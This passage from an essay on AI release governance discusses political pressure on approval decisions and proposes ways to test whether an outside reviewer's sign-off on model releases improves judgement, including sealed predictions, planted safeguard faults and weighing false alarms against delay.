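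Politics could distort the decision as well. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has its own reason to hurry, and one that dislikes a company could delay that company's models on a pretext. Published criteria would help against both haste and pretextual delay, because outsiders could see when an agency had departed from them. Senator Kelly's proposed hazard levels would supply some of these criteria, but an official would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept at each level.

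### Testing an outside signer

The published METR reviews don't show whether requiring an outsider to sign off would lead to better decisions. In February, METR rejected some of Anthropic's reasoning but not its conclusion, so even with a veto it might well have approved the same models.

A fairer test would compare judgements that each side made without seeing the other's. Before every release, the company and an outside reviewer would each write down whether they would approve it and what they expected to go wrong, then give their statements to a third party. A year later, someone would open the statements and compare them with what had happened, including failed safeguards, corrected risk ratings and cases of serious misuse. Only the disagreements would help show whose judgement was better. Suppose there were ten, and later events supported the outsider in seven. If the two were equally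 good judges, the outsider would still be right in at least seven about 17 per cent of the time, so the result would prove little. The chance of the outsider being right in at least nine would be only about 1 per cent.

The outsider could not have a veto during this trial, because if a reviewer blocks a release, nobody can find out whether the model would have done harm, and so whether the refusal was right. Even without a veto, a year may pass without harm after a reckless decision, so the comparison would work better for failed safeguards, which are fairly common, than for catastrophes.

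Planting faults would give quicker results. A developer could switch off a filter on one route into a test copy of its system, much as happened by accident with Anthropic's contractors, and see whether its own staff or the outsiders noticed first. The comparison would also have to include false alarms. Suppose 5 releases in 100 have a serious hidden flaw. The company's staff catch two of the flawed releases, while outsiders catch four but also hold up ten sound releases for 30 days each. The outsiders prevent two more bad releases but add 300 days of delay. That delay would be justified if a flaw could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it only made a chatbot rude.

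Some of the benefit of outside approval might come before the reviewer does anything. A company that expects a strict reviewer may fix its filters and drop its weaker arguments in advance, and the reviewer would then approve nearly everything. To detect this, researchers would have to compare companies' safeguards and first drafts of their arguments from before and after outside approval began. If neither had changed and the reviewer had never refused approval, the requirement would only be adding delay.
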